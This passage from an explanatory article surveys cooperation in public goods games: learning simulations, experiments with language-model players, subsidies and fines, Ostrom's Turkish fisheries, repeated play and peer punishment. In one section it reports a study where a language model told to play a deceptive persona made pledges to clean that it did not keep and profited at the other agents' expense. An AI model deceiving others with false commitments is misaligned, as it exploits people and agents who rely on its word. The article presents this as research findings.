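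Q-learners that contribute are scattered across the lattice, whereas contributing imitators form clusters. Q-learners contribute mainly when few of their neighbours do. A learner with four free-riding neighbours loses 1 − r̂ by contributing, but if one neighbour contributes too, it earns 2r̂ − 1, which is positive when r̂ is above 0.5. Keeping the unit would earn it more immediately but would lead back towards a state in which nobody contributes. Learners that value future payoffs learn to avoid this, though most still free-ride most of the time when r is just above the threshold.

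Cooperation fails if the learning rate is large or the discount factor is small. A large learning rate lets each new payoff overwrite most of what the program has learned, while a small discount factor makes the later benefit count for too little. The thresholds in the table are for a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

When players could stay out, a higher multiplier did not always increase cooperation. As r rose from 2.13 to 2.50, the share of contributors fell and the share of free-riders rose, while about half of the players stayed out. Players' estimates of the value of free-riding had caught up with their estimates for staying out, so they kept switching between the two. Their neighbours' behaviour became harder to predict, and looking far ahead became less useful.

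These simulations show that foresight can sustain contributions, but not that it does so in people. Li and colleagues ran their program for ten billion steps before measuring cooperation, whereas people in laboratories typically play ten to thirty rounds. According to the 2026 review, there is little direct experimental evidence for the principles of these models, and other models of learning may produce the same patterns. The short-sighted learner is a closer match for people whose contributions fall as they see their own earnings.

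### Language models that give and language models that keep

A *language model*, the kind of program chatbots are built on, is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers describe the game and its results so far in a written prompt, and the model replies with a choice. Unlike a Q-learner, the model does not change between rounds, so past payoffs can affect its choice only through the prompt.

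In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two institutions, each with its own pool and a multiplier of 1.6. In one institution, members could also spend a token to take three from another member or to give that member one.

Some of the models were *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows the average contribution and the share of contributions that were five tokens or fewer.

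| Model | Type | Tokens given (out of 20) | Gave 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | standard | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | standard | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | standard | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | standard | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
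| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Standard models gave more than reasoning models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself produce cooperation. The evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation is weaker, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and something else in their training could explain the difference. The only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, o3-mini, gave more as the effort rose. That trend is uncertain because the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The o1-preview figure also comes from a single run.

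The models also used the institutions differently from people. In the human experiment that the design follows, participants punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward moves one token from giver to receiver, so it adds nothing to the group's total.

### Do language models respond to the return?

Some language models, like people, give more when r̂ is higher. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large play ten rounds, and in each round every copy could contribute 10 units or nothing. The multipliers were 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, so r̂ was 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97, and contributing lowered a player's own payoff by 6.33, 3.33 or 0.33 units.

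All three models generally cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. Their cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and declined towards the last round, which was announced in the prompt. Huynh and colleagues consider the effect of the multiplier consistent with game theory, but the theory predicts that self-interested players contribute nothing in any round at any of the three values. The models' choices were closer to those of human participants than to that prediction.

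Training also affects how often language models contribute. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after further training on example answers, and after final training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round. The table shows how often they contributed when they could see up to forty past rounds.

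| Training stage | r̂ = 0.8 | r̂ = 0.6 | r̂ = 0.5 | r̂ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 60% | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| After example answers | 43% | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| After preferences or rewards | 42% | 39% | 36% | 31% |

The text predictors contributed more, but their choices hardly changed with the return, so it is doubtful that they were weighing the payoffs at all. Models from later stages of training contributed less and responded more to the return. Their lower contributions don't necessarily show better reasoning, because in a game that will probably continue, a player who free-rides can lose more from reduced future cooperation than they gain.

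The trained models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. Averaged over six games, including this one, extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points after the second stage of training and 11 after the third, but by only 1 point for the text predictors. Q-learners need to see past rounds to cooperate, but one is enough.

The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 27 per cent of its tokens when the multiplier was 1.6, 20 per cent when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues lowered it to 1.2, and 7 per cent when they raised it to 2.5. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94 per cent at all three multipliers. The results at 1.2 and 2.5 come from single runs, so the fall at 2.5 may be due to chance.

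### Messages and a deceptive free-rider

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested what happens when language models can talk to each other. Four copies of Gemma-3-12B played thirty rounds in which each could harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters split the apples and cleaners got none that round. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners could keep it steady. If too few cleaned, the apple harvest eventually shrank to nothing.

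This game has no reduced synergy factor r̂, because the benefit of cleaning comes in later rounds and goes only to players who harvest then, in shares that depend on how many others harvest. This makes it closer to a fishery than to the linear public goods game.

The prompts gave each copy a persona: neutral, benevolent or deceptive. When one deceptive player joined three benevolent ones, it earned 3.8 apples per round if nobody could send messages and 7.1 if everybody could, while the benevolent players' earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4. The deceptive players had pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested, and the other players cleaned more often when they could receive such messages. A free-rider can therefore profit from pledges that nobody can enforce. Because the prompt told this player to mislead the others, the experiment does not show how often a language model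 would do so without being told.

### Recall, wording and copies

A language model that contributes nothing may have calculated that contributing loses money, or it may be repeating an answer from its training text. The two are hard to tell apart because the public goods game is a standard textbook example and researchers often reuse the same numbers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* uses a multiplier of 1.6, as do several of the human experiments described earlier. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), which tests whether models recognise themselves in a twenty-round game, calls 1.6 the typical value.

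One model reply in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) shows signs of recall. The prompt described a "public pot" with two players and a multiplier of 1.3. The reply called this a "Public Goods Game" and said that a self-interested player should contribute nothing, because the model's contribution would not directly increase its own share. In fact, each dollar would have returned 65 cents to it. The correct answer came with a wrong reason, which suggests that the model had not worked it out from the payoffs. The reply then favoured a compromise between gaining from the pool and avoiding exploitation.

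Models that contribute a lot can also give mistaken reasons. One reason Llama-3.3-70B gave for contributing all 20 tokens was that a larger pool would raise its own payoff. But with all seven players in one institution, r̂ is only 0.23, so a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back less than 5. Contributing would raise the model's payoff only if other players' rewards or later contributions made up the difference. Confusion may therefore explain some generosity in language models, as it seems to in people. This evidence is only suggestive, since a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

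Wording changes the choices of some models more than others. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented the game as a community project in which members "invest", o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 46 per cent of its choices, down from 69 per cent, while Llama-3.3-70B behaved as before. They describe the models' behaviour as largely unchanged, although o1-mini's drop was sizeable for a single run. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, contributions fell to 2 per cent or less for all three models when they were told to be selfish. When told to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally in both.

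An error in the rules can also change the game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes four-player games with returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 per unit. It describes the highest-return game as one where total contributions are multiplied by 0.8 and then shared equally among the players. Taken literally, this gives r = 0.8 and r̂ = 0.2, so contributing would lose money for the group as well as the contributor, and a model would be right to give nothing.

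Many of these experiments also put copies of one model in the same group, so the players may choose alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses players who know how similar they are. In its model, each of the others repeats a player's choice with probability b and otherwise acts independently. Contributing becomes the equilibrium when b exceeds the threshold given earlier for q among players who think alike. In a group of four with r = 2, that threshold is 1/3. Cooperation among copies therefore does not show that a model would cooperate with players that are not copies of it. The dispute over whether similarity is a good reason to contribute applies here too.

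Setting r̂ above 1 would help separate recall from calculation. With three players and r = 4, a model that repeats the textbook answer would contribute nothing, while one that works out its payoff would contribute everything. None of the experiments described here set out to test this, and Huynh and colleagues came closest with an r̂ of 0.97. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, r̂ exceeds 1 whenever a player is alone in its institution, because the player gets back 1.6 for each token it contributes, but the reported averages do not separate such rounds. The models covered here are also either small or from early 2025 or earlier, so their results may be a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

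## What can make contributing pay when the factor is below one?

When r̂ is below 1, a self-interested player loses 1 − r̂ on each unit contributed. In the four-player example with r = 2, that loss is 0.5. A remedy has to either add at least that much to the contributor's return or raise r̂.

### Subsidies, fines, group size and ownership

If a sponsor pays each player s for every unit that player contributes, contributing a unit changes the player's payoff by r̂ − 1 + s. The player therefore gains by contributing when r̂ + s is above 1. In the example, r̂ is 0.5, so s must be above 0.5. With s = 0.6, all four players contribute and earn 1.6 each, and the sponsor pays 2.4 in total.

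The players can also fund the subsidies themselves. If the four split the cost equally, a contributor pays a quarter of their own subsidy, so s has to be above 0.67 instead of 0.5. Once everybody contributes, each player's subsidy equals their share of the cost, so each ends with the usual payoff of 1.

A fine lowers the payoff from withholding. If a player who withholds expects to lose f, contributing earns more than withholding when r̂ + f is above 1. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one free-rider in four, the fine has to be above 2 to deter anyone in the example. With an expected fine of 0.6, a free-rider earns on average −0.6, −0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 when zero, one, two or three others contribute, while a contributor earns −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

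A fine and a subsidy of the same size create the same incentive. Once everybody contributes, a sponsor still has to pay the subsidy every round, whereas nobody pays the fine and the only remaining cost is inspection. Full cooperation in the example is worth 4 units per round to the group, so inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

A large enough subsidy or fine makes people contribute even when r is below 1 and each contribution costs the group more than it returns.

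Making the group smaller raises r̂ as long as r does not fall, but with r = 2, a player in a pair only breaks even on each unit contributed. If each contributed unit instead gives every member a fixed 0.5, splitting the group of four into pairs leaves r̂ at 0.5 and cuts r from 2 to 1, so the players gain nothing by cooperating.

Private ownership is the case N = 1. The owner pays the whole cost and keeps the whole return, so r̂ equals r, and an owner who cares only about money invests whenever r is above 1. A group also gains whenever r is above 1, so private ownership removes the conflict between individual and group interests that occurs when r is between 1 and N.

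| Remedy | Contributing pays when | Four players, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy s per unit | r̂ + s > 1 | s is above 0.5 |
| Expected fine f for withholding | r̂ + f > 1 | f is above 0.5 |
| Smaller group, same r | r > N | the group has fewer than 2 members |
| Private ownership | r > 1 | already true |

### Hardin's two remedies

Hardin recommended private property for some commons and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" for others. Private property reduces the group size N to 1, and coercion imposes a fine f on free-riders.

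In a later article, also called *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin illustrated private ownership with satellite photographs from 1974. They showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa, which was a fenced private ranch full of grass. The owners had divided it into five parts and moved their animals to a new part each year, so every part had four years to recover. Nomads' herds had stripped the open land outside. The example compares private land with land that nobody controlled, so it does not show that a group of owners who agreed on the same rotation would have done worse.

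Ownership helps only if the owner bears the effects. Hardin pointed out that private property favours pollution, because a factory owner on a riverbank can easily see dirtying the water as a right. The people downstream still share the harm, so N stays large even though the bank has an owner.

Hardin relied on coercion for such cases. He argued that society should not simply appeal to the sense of responsibility of people who overuse a commons, just as it does not with bank robbers. People can mutually agree to this coercion because a vote helps to decide what everyone does, while a contribution changes only the contributor's own choice. In the example, a player who contributes loses 0.5. A player who votes for an expected fine of 0.6 on all free-riders can expect to earn 1 instead of 0, so even a purely selfish player has reason to vote for it.

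This leaves open who writes the rules, watches for offenders and collects the fines. Hardin's herders do none of these things themselves.

### Fishermen who made their own rules

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which users had done all three. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compares successes and failures, including fisheries on the Turkish coast.

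About 100 fishermen worked from small boats near Alanya. From 1960 on, growing numbers of them crowded the best sites and set their nets so close together that they blocked fish from reaching one another's nets. *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, an SES Library case record with contributors from Arizona State University, describes the remedy they developed over some 15 years. Each September, the fishermen who want to take part meet in a coffee house, agree on a list of named sites and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, when the fish reverse their migration, and one site west every day after that. This gives everybody an equal chance at the best sites. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 sites, and crews without a site for the day could rest, mend nets or fish with lines.

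The fishermen leave a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police, but it is not legally binding. They enforce it themselves through social pressure and sometimes threats of violence. Rotation makes this easier because a boat at the wrong site takes the day's fishing from one particular crew, who are there to see it and have a reason to object.

Bodrum, 400 kilometres to the west, also had a successful fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some fishermen to build trawlers and rarely enforced a rule that kept trawlers three miles offshore. Early profits attracted more boats until the fleet as a whole earned less than it spent. The total catch stayed about the same, but the catch for a given amount of fishing fell sharply. A local cooperative tried to settle the fishermen's conflicts but had disappeared by 1983, when about 400 fishermen in six groups with different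 interests were competing for the same fish.

Both accounts rest on fieldwork by Fikret Berkes. In his chapter of *Making the Commons Work*, Berkes counts Alanya as a success because catches had held steady, the area was not overcrowded and most fishermen were satisfied, but he did not have enough data to establish that the fishery was sustainable. The lottery settles who fishes where but does not limit how much anyone catches, so Alanya is better evidence that users can end disputes over fishing spots than that they can prevent overfishing.

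Ostrom names several causes for the failure at Bodrum and in the nearby Bay of Izmir. The groups were large, and their members used different equipment and planned over different time spans, so any limit would have favoured some of them over others. Turkey also gave them no easy way to reach an enforceable agreement.

From cases of long-lasting success Ostrom drew a set of design principles:

- The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
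- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- Somebody monitors the resource and its users, and reports to them.
- Penalties start small, with heavier ones in reserve.
- Users have a regular way to settle disputes.
- The state recognises their right to organise.
- In large systems, local organisations belong to larger ones.

Some of these relate directly to the threshold. Boundaries stop N from growing, and monitoring and penalties raise the expected fine. The others make users more likely to accept the rules and keep paying to enforce them.

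Ostrom found all eight in groundwater basins around Los Angeles, where water companies had once raced to pump as much as they could. Pumpers in the Mojave Desert tried similar tools, including a lawsuit over water rights and a new water agency, but failed. Their agency treated 15 underground basins as one, negotiated mainly with the largest pumpers and set up no local associations where users could discuss the problem. It suspended the lawsuit in 1974, and pumping was still unlimited when Ostrom wrote.

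These cases show that users can sometimes solve the problem themselves, but not how often they do, because Berkes chose his five fisheries from about fifty communities and picked three of them because they were known to be well run. Alanya and Bodrum also differ in group size, equipment, tourism and government policy, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one condition.

Talking also helps, although a promise adds nothing to r̂ and imposes no fine. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002) report in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* that groups in laboratory commons games consistently cooperate more when they can communicate. Ostrom (2009) notes in *Beyond Markets and States* that this contradicts the predictions of game theory. In the California basins, discussion alone did not change how much companies pumped, but it led them to start the lawsuits that produced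 enforceable limits.

### Playing again

Alanya's fishermen meet every year, and the prospect of meeting again can deter free-riding as a fine can. Suppose everybody contributes until somebody withholds, after which nobody ever contributes again. Let γ be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, as in Q-learning. It can represent patience, the chance that there will be a next round, or both.

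A player who always contributes earns r − 1 in every round. With each round counting γ times as much as the one before, the total is (r − 1)/(1 − γ). A player who withholds now takes a share of the others' contributions once, r̂ × (N − 1), and earns nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when

(r − 1)/(1 − γ) ≥ r̂ × (N − 1)

Since r = r̂ × N, this rearranges to

γ ≥ (1 − r̂) / (r̂ × (N − 1))

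In the four-player example, contributing is worth 1/(1 − γ) and withholding is worth 1.5, so γ must be at least 1/3 for contributing to pay. If players care equally about all rounds played, a one in three chance of another round is enough.

The right-hand side is the same as the threshold for q, which measures how strongly the players' choices are correlated in a single round. In both cases a contributor gives up 1 − r̂ to secure a fraction of the others' contributions, which would be worth r̂ × (N − 1) if all of them contributed. That fraction is q in the single round and γ in the repeated game. The threshold for γ therefore depends on group size in the same way, and approaches 1/r in large groups if r stays fixed.

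Under this result, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but players will not necessarily reach it. Contributing nothing in every round is also an equilibrium if players expect nobody else to contribute. Players must also be able to see when somebody has withheld, and must not make mistakes. If each player in a group of four accidentally fails to contribute 5 per cent of the time, all four contribute in about 81 per cent of rounds, and cooperation breaks down after about five rounds on average. In a group of 100, it almost certainly breaks down in the first round. Large groups therefore need a more forgiving rule, even where the threshold for γ is low.

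The threat of losing future cooperation fails when players know which round is last. Nothing follows that round, so γ is effectively 0 and a self-interested player withholds. Players in earlier rounds then have no future cooperation to protect either.

People follow this reasoning only partly, though they react strongly when the future stops mattering. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, had 168 students in Valencia play two blocks of ten rounds in groups of four with r̂ at 0.5, the same values as in the example. In the ordinary game, players gave 35 per cent of their endowment in the first block. In another version, the lowest-earning third of groups in the first block could not play in the second and only received their endowment each round. Players in this version gave 92 per cent.

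The threat should not have influenced self-interested players who reason backwards, because they would expect to earn only their endowment in the second block anyway. It matters only to people who expect the others to keep giving. Once the threat had passed, giving among the surviving groups fell from 85 per cent at the start of the second block to 28 per cent at the end. By the last round, it was not statistically distinguishable from giving in the other groups.

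The results also depended on who faced exclusion. When Eckel and colleagues excluded the lowest-earning individuals instead of the lowest-earning groups, players gave 36 per cent in the first block, about the same as in the ordinary game. A free-rider earns more than the contributors in the same group, so contributing raised a player's risk of exclusion. When groups only learned how they ranked, players gave 42 per cent, not significantly more than in the ordinary game.

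### Punishment by other players

Stopping all contributions punishes everybody, including those who contributed, so experimenters have let players punish individuals. After each round, players see what the others gave and can pay to reduce anyone's earnings. In a common version, each unit spent takes three units from the person punished.

In the four-player example, a free-rider has to lose more than 0.5 to be worse off than a contributor. At this rate, the other three can impose that loss by spending a little over 0.17 in total. But self-interested players would not punish in a single round, because punishing costs them money and earns them nothing. They would also expect no punishment from others, so they would contribute nothing.

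In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that real players do punish, and that contributions rose when players could do so. Later experiments confirmed that contributions then settle at a higher level instead of declining, with high contributors doing most of the punishing and low contributors receiving most of it. The extra cooperation does not always cover the cost of punishment, but it usually does when groups play for long enough.

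Some players punish the people who contribute most, which is called antisocial punishment. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports that Herrmann and colleagues compared cultures and found antisocial punishment common in some places and rare in others. Where it was common, they found that the option to punish did little for cooperation. It was moderate in Western Europe, where Fehr and Gächter ran their original experiments. Players may punish high contributors out of revenge. Even when they do not know who punished them, they can guess that it was a high contributor.

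Fatas and Mateu tested whether the problem came from the players or from the game. They ran the experiment in Valencia, in a region where people often punish contributors. Each group of four played twenty rounds without punishment and then twenty with it, and each player had an endowment of 50 units. In 15 groups, the public good depended on the sum of all contributions, with r̂ at 0.5. In another 14, it depended on the lowest contribution in the group, and they set the payoffs so that equal contributions earned the same in both games.

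Punishment helped little in the linear game. When the lowest contribution determined the whole group's return, punishment raised contributions substantially and left groups much better off, although players used it less and rarely punished high contributors. The payoffs may explain the difference. A player who alone gives the least gets back 2 for each extra unit, so contributing already pays once the others have contributed. That player may only need a signal that the others are willing to give more. In the linear game, a low contributor gains by staying low, so punishment has to outweigh that gain.

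Punishment always came in the second half, so part of any change could reflect experience or a fresh start. These effects cannot explain the difference between the two games, because both used the same order.

Punishment can also enforce contributions that waste the group's money. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had 232 students in Melbourne play twenty rounds in groups of four. Players received 30 units per round and could contribute up to 20. In some groups r̂ was 0.25, so r was 1 and contributing only redistributed money. In others r̂ was 0.20, so r was 0.8 and each unit contributed cost the group a fifth of a unit. In half of the groups, players could pay one unit to reduce another player's earnings by three.

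| | Given per round without punishment | Given per round with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (r̂ = 0.25) | 1.6 units | 5.6 units |
| r = 0.8 (r̂ = 0.20) | 0.7 units | 3.4 units |

Players gave several times as much when others could punish them, even though at r = 0.8 the group would have earned the most if nobody had given anything. The extra contributions alone cost each player 10.8 units over the experiment. Punishment probably cost more. Groups in this version handed out an average of 39 penalty points over the first 19 rounds, and at four units lost per point that comes to 39 units per player. A few punitive groups account for much of this average, since half the groups used 12 points or fewer.

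Abbink and colleagues then asked 115 other people how appropriate each contribution was in the game with r = 0.8, and paid them for matching the most common answer. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. The researchers suggest that players were applying a norm of fairness or generosity that serves groups well in other settings. They concede that some players may instead have used punishment to extract money, since each unit someone else contributes brings the punisher 0.2. Either motive raises the expected fine, and r̂ + f can exceed 1 even when r does not.

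### Who pays for the punishing?

A player who punishes a free-rider bears the cost alone, while everybody gains if the free-rider starts to contribute. Punishing is therefore a contribution to a public good, and players can leave it to others. Economists and biologists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*.

The problem is worse in larger groups. In the four-player example, one player can make free-riding unprofitable by spending 0.17 on a fine, and gets back 0.5 if the fine leads the free-rider to contribute even once. In a group of 100 with r = 2, the fine has to be 0.98, which costs the punisher 0.33, and each extra contribution returns only 0.02 to the punisher. The free-rider would have to contribute for 17 rounds before the punisher recovered the cost.

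In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more spread. Hintze and Adami find that punishment lowers the threshold for cooperation, which is r̂ = 1 without punishment, by the expected fine, but the fine depends on how many punishers there are. Suppose that a free-rider whose partners all punish loses 0.8, and that a punisher whose partners all free-ride spends 0.2. With r̂ at 0.5, contributors who punish earn more than free-riders only if they make up more than 70 per cent of the population. Below that share free-riders earn more, so punishers cannot take over a population that starts without them.

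Contributors who never punish do better still, because they benefit from punishment without giving up any of their own payoff to carry it out. Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, call them "secondary free riders". They simulated 1,024 players in groups of five, with offspring inheriting their parents' tendencies to contribute and to punish. Punishment could not establish cooperation at r = 3 (r̂ = 0.6). At r = 4 (r̂ = 0.8), players contributed about 80 per cent of the time if punishing took little from the punisher's payoff and much from the free-rider's. Once free-riders had almost disappeared, punishing no longer brought any advantage, so the tendency to punish could fade by chance and free-riders could return.

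One proposed answer is for players to punish both free-riders and those who fail to punish them, so that complying and enforcing are everyone's safest choice. But this supports whatever rule the group has, and Abbink and colleagues cite theoretical work in which strong enough punishment can uphold any norm, however foolish.

Players can instead pay for enforcement in advance through a common fund, as taxpayers pay for a police force. Anyone who doesn't pay into the fund can be identified even when everyone contributes to the original game, so the fund can penalise them too. Interaction among neighbours can also make contributing pay. In simulations by Helbing and colleagues that Hintze and Adami describe, players copied successful neighbours, and contributors who punished could win out when punishment was effective enough for its cost.

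Ostrom's answer is that groups can set up rules and enforcement in many small steps, as water companies did in the California basins. If it took one large step, nobody would have reason to go first, just as nobody has reason to stop pumping first. The companies began with associations that charged modest dues, which paid for studies of how much water was left, something no company had known on its own. The studies showed the companies what they stood to lose and that others were willing to share costs, which made larger commitments easier to accept. The state paid a third of the cost of the lawsuits that fixed each company's share of the water, in effect subsidizing the rule-making.
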